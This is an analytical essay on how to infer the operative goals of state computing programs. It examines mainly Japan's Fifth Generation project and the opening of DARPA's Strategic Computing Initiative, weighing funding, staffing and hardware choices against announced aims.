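# Inferring the real objectives of national AI programs from the state computing programs of the 1980s

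## What it means to ask what a state program is really for

During the 1980s, Japan, the United States, Britain, the European Community, India and China each started a state program to advance computing. A ministry or agency chose a direction for research, funded it with public money and told the public what benefits to expect. These included stronger industry, better weapons, independence from foreign suppliers and, in several cases, machines that could reason. Officials, journalists and economists have disagreed ever since about whether those promises explain what the sponsors did with the money. The disagreement still matters because governments now announce national programs in artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, and anyone who forecasts their behavior has to decide how much weight to give the announcements.

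Japan's program became the best-known case. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which steered Japanese industrial policy, launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. In June 1992 a New York Times story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the effort as "fizzling to a close" after $400 million, without technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, replied to such critics that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They said MITI had set out to fund basic research that would benefit the international community, and had succeeded.

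Nakamura and Shibuya agree with the newspaper that the project gave Japanese firms little to sell, but they disagree with it about the project's purpose. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on that purpose. The commercial record alone can't show whether Nakamura and Shibuya afterward chose a goal that the project could meet, or whether the press judged the project against a goal that Japan's rivals had imagined for it.

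### Announced goal, operative goal, outcome

Sociologists met the same difficulty in hospitals. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), Charles Perrow complained that scholars who studied organizations rarely studied their goals, and he proposed looking for those goals in operating policies. He distinguished official goals, the general purposes stated in an organization's charter, annual reports and public statements, from operative goals, which "designate the ends sought through the actual operating policies of the organization" (as quoted on Quotewise). Official goals leave out the many choices among ways of reaching a stated end and the order of priority when several ends compete, both of which govern behavior. A hospital's trustees may say that it exists for patient care, teaching and research, but the way it allocates beds and salaries may suggest different goals.

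Vague goals help a program keep its supporters. Kerr (1975), writing about systems that reward the wrong behavior, pointed out that an official goal such as health care for all Americans offends nobody, while an operative goal loses supporters because it specifies where the money will come from. The planning of the Fifth Generation project followed the same pattern. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, who had worked on the project. A committee and its subcommittee met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 and discussed five lines of work: machines for logical inference, machines for large databases, fast workstations, distributed computers, and supercomputers for scientific calculation. Everybody could support a new generation of computers, but the decision to build it around inference and knowledge bases, and to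 leave out scientific supercomputing, meant money for some researchers and none for others.

A state program's announced goal is the purpose that its sponsor, the ministry or agency that proposes and runs it, states in plans, speeches and budget requests. Its operative goal is the purpose that best explains the choices people actually made about its money, staff and direction. Its outcome is what it produced, which may match neither goal. People who ask for a program's "real objective" usually mean its operative goal.

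Announced goals need careful reading because they change as others retell them. The Los Angeles Times, in *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), recalled the Japanese plan as a multibillion-dollar campaign, comparable to the American moon landing, to build a machine that would think and talk. Furukawa described the target as a prototype with a thousand processors and a specified speed. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the whole investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. An American who judged the project by the moon-landing version was holding it to a goal that MITI had not budgeted for. But Furukawa wrote after the project was over, when its staff had every reason to remember the modest version.

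Operative goals need even more care, since nobody observes them directly. A claim about an operative goal is a hypothesis, and "best explains" means that it has to explain the same choices better than some rival hypothesis does. The claim is not an accusation, since in many programs the operative goal will turn out to be the announced one.

Perhaps no purpose explains the choices well. *Theorizing about organizations* (2019) describes how Perrow's later work took up bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information and attention, and applied it to leaders too. On this view, leaders' goals are never fully rational, and new ones appear along the way. The same work also discusses the "garbage can" theory, in which problems, ready-made solutions and people with time to spare come together partly by chance, and the participants supply a coherent purpose afterwards. This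 could plausibly happen in a ten-year research program. The inquiry therefore has to include "no settled purpose" among the candidate answers, or it will find a plan even where none existed.

### Why the outcome does not reveal the goal

A program's results are an unreliable guide to what its sponsor wanted, because sponsors fail at things they sincerely attempt and bring about things they never thought of. The management theorist Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. His maxim is useful against managers who keep excusing a bad system by its good intentions, but not for inferring a sponsor's aims.

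John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who created the AI programming language Lisp, predicted that the Japanese project would partly fail, though he did not doubt anyone's sincerity. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), a response to a book that warned Americans about the project, he expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he called straightforward engineering. He was less optimistic about common-sense reasoning, which required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the project's institute and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". Unlike the eventual failure, this gap in staffing is evidence about the project's purpose, though it has more than one possible explanation. The sponsor may not have ranked common sense very high among its goals, or it may have lacked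 the right people. McCarthy thought the problem a poor fit for engineers on three-year loans from computer companies.

Judging a program's purpose by its commercial results also requires knowing how often such programs pay off. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, used records of 237 research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1959 and 1992. She found no clear link between the consortia and the competitiveness of the industries concerned. In 398 questionnaire responses, research managers at participating firms named researcher training and greater awareness of research as the main benefits, and did not regard the consortia as critical to their competitive position. If modest commercial results were normal, they were to be expected whether MITI wanted sales or science, so one more such result is weak evidence of which it wanted.

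A program's success is also a poor guide to what it was for. Japan's project on very large scale integrated circuits, which Sakakibara dates to 1975–1985, cost 130 billion yen, 22 percent of it from the government, and Japanese chipmakers led the world afterwards. Foreign governments concluded that the state had aimed at leadership and achieved it. Sakakibara cautions that governments recruit firms that already have strong research, so a good result may come from the firms. She and Lee Branstetter tried to correct for this by comparing the same firms before, during and after participation. They estimated that one additional project a year raised a firm's patents per research dollar by 4 to 8 percent, which is a real effect but far short of world leadership.

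State programs can also succeed in ways that nobody announced as goals. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven judged that the project's major impact outside Japan was to change how governments organized the research they sponsored. According to Treleaven, European companies and universities had previously had very little contact, even within one country. MITI is very unlikely to have spent 54 billion yen to bring them together. Britain's Alvey Programme is harder to judge. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, reports that its backers justified it largely by national competitiveness, while its achievements were research targets met and new networks between industry and universities. Britain's market shares fell during the program's lifetime, a disappointment that Ray, who had been one of its evaluators,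 stated plainly. The existence of the networks does not establish whether anyone in London had wanted them for their own sake.

### A state is several bodies

Even a full record of choices would not reveal a single purpose for "Japan" or "Britain", because no one person or office makes all of a state's choices. MITI proposed the Fifth Generation project and paid for it, but according to Furukawa's account, the ministry had to make "strenuous efforts" every year to get the budget from the Ministry of Finance. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the government laboratory researcher who conceived the project, had a scientific program he believed in. The computer companies lent the staff, about forty people at first, all under 35.

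Ray's interviews in Japan revealed friction at most of these points. Companies' industrial ambitions conflicted with MITI's view of its own policy objectives, and MITI had rivals in other ministries. In earlier joint projects, firms had generally kept to themselves any knowledge that was close to a product. Those projects still worked tolerably well because everyone had the same clear goal of catching up with IBM. Once Japanese firms had caught up, they lost that shared goal, and the case for MITI as a broker among them weakened. That gave MITI a reason of its own to find a new mission. The Fifth Generation project may therefore have been a bid to keep MITI relevant, though this doesn't show that it was.

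Firms, too, could join a government project for reasons its sponsor did not share. Sakakibara notes that after 1961 Japan sharply reduced research subsidies to individual companies, and a company that wanted significant support had to enter a consortium. A company might also join to test a new line of business. The ministry could be seeking shared knowledge while member firms in the same project wanted the subsidy.

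Perrow called such an arrangement multiple leadership. He expected it where important groups have diverging interests and each has the power to protect its own, especially where an organization has several goals and no precise way to tell whether it has reached them. Government research programs fit this description well, so one program can have several operative goals at once, each belonging to a different body.

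Considering many ministries, firms and professors makes explanation a little too easy, because one of them will always have wanted whatever happened. A claim about an operative goal is useful only if it names the body that held the goal and a choice that body controlled. Fuchi's preferences, for example, can explain the choice of programming language but not why the Ministry of Finance kept paying.

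### The machines the sponsors wanted

The sponsors' choices make sense only in light of the computers of the time. An ordinary computer follows a design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. A programmer has to spell out every step. Around 1980, AI researchers hoped to escape both constraints.

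An expert system replaces some of the spelled-out steps with knowledge. Its builders interview a specialist, write down the specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules, and add a general component, the inference engine, that chains the rules together until it reaches a diagnosis or a recommendation. Edward Feigenbaum, who co-wrote the book McCarthy was reviewing, led a group that had built such programs for chemistry and medicine. Expert systems were useless on problems their rules didn't cover, but by 1983, in McCarthy's judgment, they were starting to produce results that companies would pay for.

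Logic programming takes the idea further. The programmer states facts and rules, and the machine searches for an answer. Suppose a program contains the facts that Anna is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Clara, along with the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Clara's grandparent, the machine looks for a chain of inferences that proves an answer, and arrives at Anna. The idea came from Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London, and Prolog was the language built on it. American AI laboratories mostly used Lisp, so MITI's adoption of Prolog was also a decision not to follow the Americans. Engineers measured the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second. The Japanese target was between 100 million and 1 billion, while a typical workstation at the time managed around 100,000.

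Nobody expected a thousandfold gain from one processor. A parallel machine uses many at once, and the main difficulty is dividing a problem so that the processors are not constantly waiting for one another. Logic programming seemed to offer a solution because a set of rules does not, in principle, fix the order in which a machine must try them, so different processors can try different rules. The *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* credits Fuchi with seeing early that logic programming would link parallel hardware to programs that work with knowledge.

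Then the sponsors had to choose between special-purpose AI hardware and general-purpose workstations. The special hardware had circuits designed for the operations that Lisp or Prolog performs most often. A workstation, a desk-sized computer for one engineer, used a standard microprocessor that could run any language but at first ran these two much less efficiently. Sponsors who chose the special hardware were betting that it would stay ahead of standard chips, which improved every year and whose makers could spread design costs over far more customers. The bet failed in Japan and elsewhere. When MITI closed the main project in 1993, it funded two more years of work, largely to move the software onto ordinary Unix machines, because few people outside the project owned the special hardware that the large programs needed.

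### The programs in order of date

Ray cites a count of some twenty other national programs that followed the Japanese announcement. He adds that Japan's competitors used the project extensively to justify intervening more in their own industries. The dates below cannot show whether the project caused those interventions or was only used to justify them. Sources also differ on some of the dates. Ray dates the Alvey Programme from 1983 to 1988, while Sakakibara puts its start in 1984.

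| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | Japan presents the Fifth Generation plan at an international conference. |
| 1982 | Japan's government and computer firms found the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. In Britain a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommends shared research among firms. |
| 1983 | Britain starts the Alvey Programme, worth £350 million. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, starts the Strategic Computing Initiative. |
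| 1984 | The European Community starts ESPRIT, its program for information technology. The US Congress relaxes antitrust law for joint research. |
| 1986 | China approves the 863 Program, a plan for high technology that includes computing. |
| 1988 | India founds the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a supercomputer. The Alvey Programme reaches the end of its planned five years. |
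| October 1989 | Japanese researchers show a Fifth Generation machine in the United States. |
| June 1992 | Japan's government offers the project's software free to anyone, foreigners included. |
| March 1993 | MITI closes the Fifth Generation project after eleven years, one more than planned. |
| 1993 | DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative comes to an end. |

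## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1993

MITI presented the Fifth Generation plan to an international conference in October 1981, after two years of committee work organized by its Electronics Policy Division. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a nonprofit founded by government and industry in 1967, ran the committee's secretariat. The committee's findings came out that autumn as JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The committee members wrote the report before anyone knew how the project would turn out, so it is better evidence of what MITI promised than the recollections that officials and critics published in the 1990s.

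### The announced goal

The planners wanted a computer for the 1990s that people could use without training. It would accept speech, pictures and ordinary sentences, draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and write much of its own software. Their targets included a translation program that could handle 100,000 words in several languages, a question-answering program that could work with at least 10,000 rules, and a program that could play the board game Go at about first-grade level. They planned to have a prototype ready in 1990.

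The planners' reasons for the project mixed economics with social policy. Japanese factories had become far more productive, but farms, fisheries, shops and offices had hardly changed, and the planners hoped the new machines would close the gap. They also expected the machines to save energy and help the country look after an aging population. They argued that Japan, with few natural resources and a well-educated workforce, should build industries on information, which would help it "to meet international competition". In their view, Japan no longer needed to chase more advanced countries and should set itself "goals of leadership and creativity" in research. They thought a lead in computers would give it "bargaining power", and that an economic power also had a duty to invest in such an advanced field. The project would also be an experiment in organizing advanced research, since they expected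 most later national projects to need similar organizations.

The list was long enough to justify almost any later decision, but the people who did the detailed planning had narrower interests. Five of the task group's ten members, including Fuchi, came from MITI's Electro-Technical Laboratory, and only one came from a private manufacturer. Fuchi also chaired the subcommittee on basic theory, where the computer makers had no seats, though they did have seats on the subcommittee for computer architecture.

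### Who paid

MITI expected the companies to share the cost. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, put the ten-year budget at about 50 billion yen, half the ministry's original proposal, because the companies declined to contribute. By Ray's count, the state had spent about 54 billion yen by the end of the original ten years, and the companies had contributed nothing.

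Eight companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp) agreed to lend researchers to the new institute, ICOT, at the government's expense. Hitachi's president, Katsushige Mita, accepted the presidency of the venture. But Cusumano thought only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm. ICOT opened with 40 to 50 researchers and had about 90 in 1989. In all, 184 people worked there during the first ten years.

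The companies had paid their share of the costs in several earlier MITI consortia, and they were doing so again in another that began in 1985. The table gives figures from Ray and Cusumano.

| Project | Years | What MITI wanted from it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTAC | 1962–1966 | A computer to compete with IBM's 1401 | Half from the state, half from the companies |
| New Series | 1972–1976 | A range of computers to match IBM's 370 | 70.3 billion yen from the state and a similar sum from the companies |
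| VLSI | 1976–1980 | Production methods for denser chips | 72 billion yen, 30 billion of it from the state |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1993 | A parallel computer for reasoning from stored knowledge | About 54 billion yen, all from the state |
| Sigma | 1985–1990 | Shared software tools on Unix workstations | About 25 billion yen from the state and the companies |

Sakakibara's larger total for the VLSI project covers a longer period, but the state's share of it is also just under 30 billion yen.

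MITI had paid the whole cost of some projects since the 1960s, but this time it was unusual in that MITI asked the companies for money and they refused. Cusumano gave two reasons. The research was risky and had no immediate commercial use. ICOT also put its researchers in common laboratories with strict common targets, which made it hard for a company to spend the money on its own projects or get ahead of the others if something proved valuable. The VLSI project, by contrast, had a clear technical objective that suited all its members' business plans, and most of the work stayed with the companies.

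The computer makers' refusal to pay half the project's cost shows what they expected from it, but MITI's request is better evidence of the ministry's own aims. A ministry that saw the project as a gift to world science would have had little reason to ask them for the money. After they refused, MITI went ahead at half the size instead of redesigning the project around something they would pay for.

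### What ICOT built, and what evaluators made of it

In the first phase, from 1982 to 1984, ICOT's researchers surveyed existing work and built a logic programming workstation for their own use, the personal sequential inference machine (PSI). Its main language was ESP, an extended form of Prolog. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines, 1984) put the speed of this first machine at 30,000 logical inferences a second.

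The second phase, from 1985 to 1988, aimed to make many processors work together. The researchers linked PSI machines into the Multi-PSI and found that Prolog did not suit it. Prolog tries its rules one after another, going back to try the next when one fails, which is a procedure for a single processor. After some criticism, the researchers developed another language, Flat Guarded Horn Clauses, in which each rule starts with a short test called a guard. Many processors can check guards at the same time, and once a rule passes its test, the program commits to that rule and drops the alternatives. Unlike Prolog, it cannot go back later to look for a second answer, so the researchers gained parallelism by giving up some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive.

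The third phase, which began in 1989, was meant to produce the full machine with 1,000 processors, but by then the hardware was running a year or two late. According to the Information Processing Society of Japan's online Computer Museum, ICOT ended up with five models of its parallel inference machine. The PIM/p had 512 processors and the PIM/m had 256. Ray reports that the three largest machines shown at ICOT's conference in June 1992 had 256 each. MITI extended the project by a year so that researchers could keep trying to reach 1,000.

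A visiting panel of American experts, supported by the US National Science Foundation, reviewed ICOT's progress through 1987. Cusumano quotes their praise for its "superb software engineering design work". The panel also worried that ICOT depended too much on logic programming, and noted that it had no direct work on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules.

Feigenbaum and colleagues, evaluating the project as it entered its eleventh year, reported a speed of about 150 million inferences a second, within the planned range. They called KL1, the programming system for the parallel machines, excellent. But the applications existed only as demonstrations. The computer makers had become disenchanted, partly because customers saw nothing they could use and partly because ICOT had tied everything to Prolog, which few programmers knew. Feigenbaum had warned Americans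 in 1983 that they could lose their lead because of this project, so he had no obvious reason to play down its results.

In June 1992, Treleaven called the project a major success. He conceded that relying on logic alone now looked like a mistake and that hopes for speech recognition had been too high, but said there had been no real alternative to logic in 1982. He most valued the planning process, in which Japan's experts gathered information from around the world, agreed on a direction and passed the result to industry. Most of that was over before ICOT opened, so it is an odd reason to praise the ten years that followed.

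Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, asked whether the usual arguments for joint research applied to the Fifth Generation project. Combining the skills of different companies may have mattered less than in the VLSI project. A temporary institute with borrowed staff did work well in a country where researchers rarely changed employers, and the main benefit was that knowledge spread beyond the project. They still doubted that later projects could use it as a model. The result was therefore mixed for one of the goals MITI had announced in 1981, which was to experiment with how research was organized.

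### Overtaking the American computer industry

Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the project as a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry. Many Americans, including Feigenbaum, believed this in the early 1980s, and their alarm had consequences in Washington. MITI had given them grounds for alarm. In Ray's history, the ministry's computer consortia were largely answers to IBM, with one responding to the 1401, another to the 360 and a third to the 370. The planners of 1981 wrote about competition, leadership and bargaining power, so Nakamura and Shibuya's claim that competitiveness "was never the goal" cannot be right about what MITI announced. Nakamura and Shibuya were also not disinterested, since a library record shows that they first published their study in 1995 through MITI's own research institute.

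The spending is harder to reconcile with a campaign to overtake anyone. MITI gave companies 70.3 billion yen over about five years to match the IBM 370, and required them to contribute a similar sum. It spent 54 billion yen on the Fifth Generation over ten or eleven years, roughly a third as much per year even before allowing for inflation.

MITI also ran a separate supercomputer project for a market that American firms then dominated. It began in 1981 and lasted nine years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. Gaines described its target as a machine doing ten billion arithmetic operations a second, which would have competed directly with the successors of the American Cray-1. He complained that much of the press had lumped the two projects together. The Fifth Generation planners kept them apart, and left the development of faster electronic devices out of their program because MITI had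 assigned that work elsewhere.

Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi behaved very differently in the supercomputer project and at ICOT. *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), a review of Scott Callon's critical history of MITI's consortia, *Divided Sun*, reports that when NEC and Hitachi engineers came to a Fujitsu site to work on the supercomputer, Fujitsu barred them from the shuttle bus in case they overheard something and told them to stay in their rooms except to go to the bathroom. At ICOT, people from the same three companies worked side by side for years. Ray suggests that they could because the research was so basic that nobody had secrets to lose. This contrast is good evidence of where the companies expected to make money, but only indirect evidence of MITI's objectives.

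McCarthy wrote in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that in 1983 he found ICOT holding open conferences in English, publishing a journal in English and welcoming scientific visitors. This openness would have hindered a ministry that hoped to take rivals by surprise. But Treleaven noted that ICOT's committees and conferences also collected information from all over the world and got it quickly to Japanese companies. Shortly before the 1981 conference, British officials looking for industrial links with Japan had found the Japanese mainly interested in British academic work on AI. According to Ray, the AI researcher Donald Michie reportedly said that this would be like "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". The planners had also decided against a truly international project, preferring a national one with Japan "having the liberty to decide its course".

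These facts make it unlikely that MITI expected the Fifth Generation to win markets within a few years. The ministry may still have aimed in the longer term for Japan to lead the research that would produce the computers of the 1990s. The planners stated this aim openly, and hoped that the computer industry would be the mainstay of the economy by the 1990s.

### Original research and a better society

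McCarthy thought MITI wanted to end Japan's dependence on foreign ideas. In 1983 he called the project an attempt "to break out of the habit of copying". He wrote this before there was any failure to excuse, and he had no stake in MITI's reputation, so his account is stronger evidence here than Nakamura and Shibuya's. It also agrees with the 1981 report, which stated that the project's purpose was not to follow or imitate other advanced countries.

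McCarthy explained why people in Japan cared about original research. They thought that relying on imported science lost the country respect, abroad and at home. They also had an economic concern, that Japan needed its own technology to keep advancing at the same rate. For the Japanese officials of 1981, original research and long-run competitiveness were largely the same policy, and the record does not settle which of them MITI really wanted. The project was only partly original. Logic programming came from Marseille and London, and ICOT's ideas about dataflow, a way of letting each step of a calculation run as soon as its inputs are ready, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some Japanese university scientists complained that the project still relied too much on the West.

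Garvey (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, presents the project as the first large national AI program free of both military influence and corporate profit motives, and oriented around public goods. On his account, American computer experts portrayed it as an economic threat although it planned no commercial technologies. The claim about commercial technologies is true of ICOT, which neither sold nor licensed products. The 1981 report also partly supports his account. It raises concerns about old people's health care and poor working conditions in farming and fishing, and warns against letting governments use computers "as a tool for governing people".

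ICOT's staffing fits these social goals less well. If MITI had ranked the social uses highly, ICOT would have needed people working on them, or at least on the abilities they depend on. A computer needs some common sense to help an elderly patient who describes a problem in ordinary Japanese, but McCarthy had found nobody at ICOT working on common sense. In ICOT's defense, its first phase was for building tools, and applications were to come later. Ten years on, though, the applications were still demonstrations. In 1996 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan published an article titled *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?*. The social goals probably influenced how the planners described the project's uses, but it is difficult to find a decision about money or staff that those goals explain.

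### The ministry's mission and its budget

Callon noted that MITI's bet on special-purpose hardware had been reasonable, since American AI researchers shared it and companies such as Symbolics were selling such machines at a good profit. When cheap Unix workstations from Apollo and Sun took over, the Japanese companies wanted to move the research onto them, but MITI's officials kept to the special machines. According to Callon, they did so because the Ministry of Finance and the taxpayers wanted to see "something in metal" for their money. A special-purpose computer was visible, whereas the cleverness of a workstation was mostly in its software.

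Ray found much the same explanation in *Nature*, which reported in March 1992 that MITI had told the Ministry of Finance it would build a machine with 1,000 processors and then had to continue. By the mid-1980s, other approaches to parallel computing had looked more promising.

ICOT's changes of direction fit this account fairly well. Its researchers replaced Prolog with a new parallel language midway through the project, and the planners dropped their idea of developing new chip technology alongside it, but the project kept the large machine. The Ministry of Finance was unlikely to ask about the choice of programming language, whereas anyone could check how many processors the machine had.

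MITI was paying for workstations, so ignorance of them is not a good explanation. Its Sigma project, which began in 1985, put shared software tools on Unix workstations, and nearly a dozen manufacturers agreed to make the hardware and operating systems. But Sigma's tools had no real advantage over what software houses already sold, and critics accused MITI of pushing companies toward technology that lagged behind the best available. This weakens the idea that MITI officials were shrewdly protecting a budget, and the ministry may simply have been slow.

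The 1981 planners had written rules for this situation. The basic ideas were to stand unless someone "clearly detects an error", so that the project would not drift when its leaders changed. But the final target was to take in the latest developments and change in the intermediate stages if necessary. MITI's officials therefore had written permission to revise the machine but did not use it.

Callon saw another attraction for the ministry in futuristic research on reasoning machines, which was so far from the market that it threatened nobody's sales. Japan's trade surplus with the United States had been doubling about every two years, and American officials had begun to object to Japanese industrial policy as well as to tariffs. The VLSI project had been one source of friction. Ray reports that the American semiconductor industry's association believed American antitrust law would forbid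 such subsidies.

As evidence, Callon cited TRON, a company-run and company-funded project to develop a new family of Japanese microprocessors and operating systems. In his view, it was meant to loosen Microsoft and Intel's hold on personal computers, and MITI backed it quietly because an official project with that aim would have inflamed the trade dispute.

Cusumano's account explains TRON without a hidden role for MITI. Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, conceived the project and started it in 1984, and companies then agreed to do the work. Sakamura had ties to MITI through the Fifth Generation task group, but by 1988 AT&T and IBM had joined the TRON association, and MITI was supporting Unix, a rival system. If MITI was secretly behind TRON, it was also holding TRON back as a competitor of its own Sigma project. The argument that trade friction made basic research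 attractive to MITI does not depend on the TRON story, and is more plausible without it.

The ministry's next steps are better evidence that it wanted a continuing mission. Hwang Hye-ran (1992), in a Korean-language assessment of the Fifth Generation, reports that the founding committee for a successor, the Real World Computing program, met on May 19 and 20, 1992, about two weeks before the conference at which Japan presented the Fifth Generation's results. Treleaven, who had read the successor's planning documents, wrote that the 1982 plan would be almost identical to them if logic were replaced with neural networks throughout. MITI was to pay for about 90 percent of the new program. The program's director, a former MITI official, said there was no intention of building even a prototype, so if the Ministry of Finance had insisted on hardware in the 1980s, it no longer did.

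A ministry that needed a mission would behave this way, starting a new program as the old one ended and changing the subject but keeping the form, and so would one that sincerely believed in state support for basic research. MITI had been protective of its territory before. According to Ray, it enlarged the VLSI project partly because it felt that the national telephone company, NTT, had intruded with a chip project of its own. This makes the institutional motive more believable but doesn't prove it.

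### Japanese script and a market for chips

J. Marshall Unger, a linguist, argued in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) that the project was a wrong answer to a real problem, the difficulty of using Japanese writing on computers. Japanese uses thousands of characters, too many for an ordinary keyboard. A machine that could understand speech or handwriting would remove this handicap, but Unger thought it an illusion that enough computing power would do so. When the 1981 planners described the office of the future, they listed "Japanized office automation" that handled the language in a natural way first.

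From 1971 to 1980, MITI had already put about 22 billion yen into a pattern recognition project, largely for reading Japanese characters. Toshiba and Fujitsu made products from the results, including machines that read addresses for the post office. ICOT also studied Japanese grammar, but most of that work went on in a subsidiary project, the Japan Electronic Dictionary Research Center. Concern about the script can account for that part of the program, but not for the choice of Prolog or the 1,000 processors, where ICOT put most of its effort.

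Gaines explained the project's aims through the economics of chips. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, and he calculated that the industry's output in 1984 already came to about 25 chips for every person in the world. He argued that only consumers, not professional users, could keep absorbing that growth, and that they would buy computers only if anyone could operate them. In his view, this was why the project pursued speech recognition and stored expertise.

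Gaines's explanation shows well why a country with a large chip industry would find such computers appealing, but there is little evidence for it as an account of MITI's purpose. If chip makers had seen the project as a way to sell their surplus, they would have had good reason to contribute, but they refused. The only machine that spread at all, Mitsubishi's PSI, went to research laboratories, where few people outside ICOT's own projects seem to have used it. The planners' decision to drop new chip technology is also evidence against Gaines's explanation. Somebody in MITI may have had this benefit in mind, but it isn't needed to explain any of the decisions on record.

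### Whose goals they were

Several of these explanations hold up if each is applied to the group that could act on it. Fuchi and his colleagues from the Electro-Technical Laboratory, who dominated the task group, wanted to build parallel machines for logic programming, and the project kept to that plan from 1982 to the end. At the 1992 conference Fuchi was still defending parallel processing as the core of future technology. The companies wanted as little to do with the project as they decently could, and by 1992 NEC was exhibiting its ICOT equipment without the company's logo. The Ministry of Finance wanted something to show for the money, if Callon and *Nature* are right. It therefore seems unlikely that the project had no settled purpose. The long list of benefits in 1981 does look like a collection of everyone's hopes, but the technical core was too stable for that to explain the whole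 project.

MITI's own goal is the hardest to determine. Nearly every source agrees that it wanted Japan to do original research and to lead in it. But the ministry also had an interest in keeping a mission after Japanese companies had caught up with IBM. These motives cannot be separated using the record, because either would have led MITI to fund basic research in a central institute. ICOT's openness is also not enough to tell whether MITI was being generous, gathering knowledge or calming the Americans, since open conferences served all three purposes.

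MITI's two motives conflicted only once, when workstations overtook the special hardware. Its interest in the research was a reason to switch to workstations, while its promise to the Ministry of Finance was a reason to keep the special hardware. MITI kept it, which is some evidence that the promise mattered more, but Fuchi's group believed in its machines and would have argued for keeping them anyway. Records of the yearly budget negotiations between the two ministries in the mid-1980s could settle the question.

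## The American Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 to 1993

The American program offers better evidence of its sponsor's internal arguments than the Japanese one, because the plan went through several drafts and historians later interviewed the people who had fought over them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Defense Department, published the final version, *Strategic Computing*, on 28 October 1983. In it, DARPA announced that it would create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" to address critical defense problems. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the program, on top of its ordinary budget for computing research.

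Most of what outsiders know about how this happened comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned the history, but its relationship with the historians was bad. The agency's contractors wanted the right to approve the manuscript. A new office director tried to cancel the work, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help DARPA's enemies. The money ran out before the historians had finished. They never got the full access to records that DARPA had promised, and found better documents in the garages and attics of former employees. They did not think anyone was covering up a scandal, but they found that the program's veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. Roland thought the veterans wanted a version they could all support, and he never found one. Their disagreement is a reason to expect that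 the program had more than one operative goal.

### What Kahn wanted and what Cooper could sell

Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, had run DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, since 1979. He had earlier helped design the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. In the 1960s the office had funded a few universities generously, notably MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and had asked few questions about what the work produced. Around 1970 Congress briefly barred the Defense Department from doing basic research, and from 1975 a new DARPA director, George Heilmeier, demanded practical results. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the office's spending in the early 1970s to 42 percent in 1980.

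Kahn took the job on condition that the budget would grow, and by 1982 it had recovered to $82 million. He wanted much more because he believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to large advances, and that the universities had more good researchers than money to support them. He had begun asking for more money two years before MITI announced the Fifth Generation project, so his aim can't have started as a response to Japan. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, called Kahn the researchers' agent in Washington and said that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves".

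Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in July 1981, had previously run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. He also held a second post in the Pentagon and was helping to plan President Reagan's increase in defense spending. He wanted DARPA to do more with industry and less with universities, where he thought too much of the money produced only paper studies. When he asked his staff for new ideas, Kahn proposed a large computing program, and the two men toured the country to test reactions to it. University researchers were enthusiastic, but companies were cool to the idea, much as Japan's computer makers had been when MITI asked them to help pay for the Fifth Generation.

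Cooper then privately sounded out members of Congress and their staffs. They were willing to find the money, but he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal. To Cooper, this meant naming the military systems the research would make possible and when DARPA would have them. Kahn resisted, comparing the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought naming specific applications was something of a fool's errand. Cooper also knew the research was uncertain, but he accepted that a bigger budget required this kind of pitch.

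### Three drafts in thirteen months

In his first draft, written in September 1982, Kahn proposed a six-year program covering chips, new kinds of supercomputer, and AI software general enough to serve many uses. To show why the work was urgent, he wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on this kind of AI, which he called "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". He listed seven possible uses, including a pilot's assistant, but expected that only one or two could make much progress in six years.

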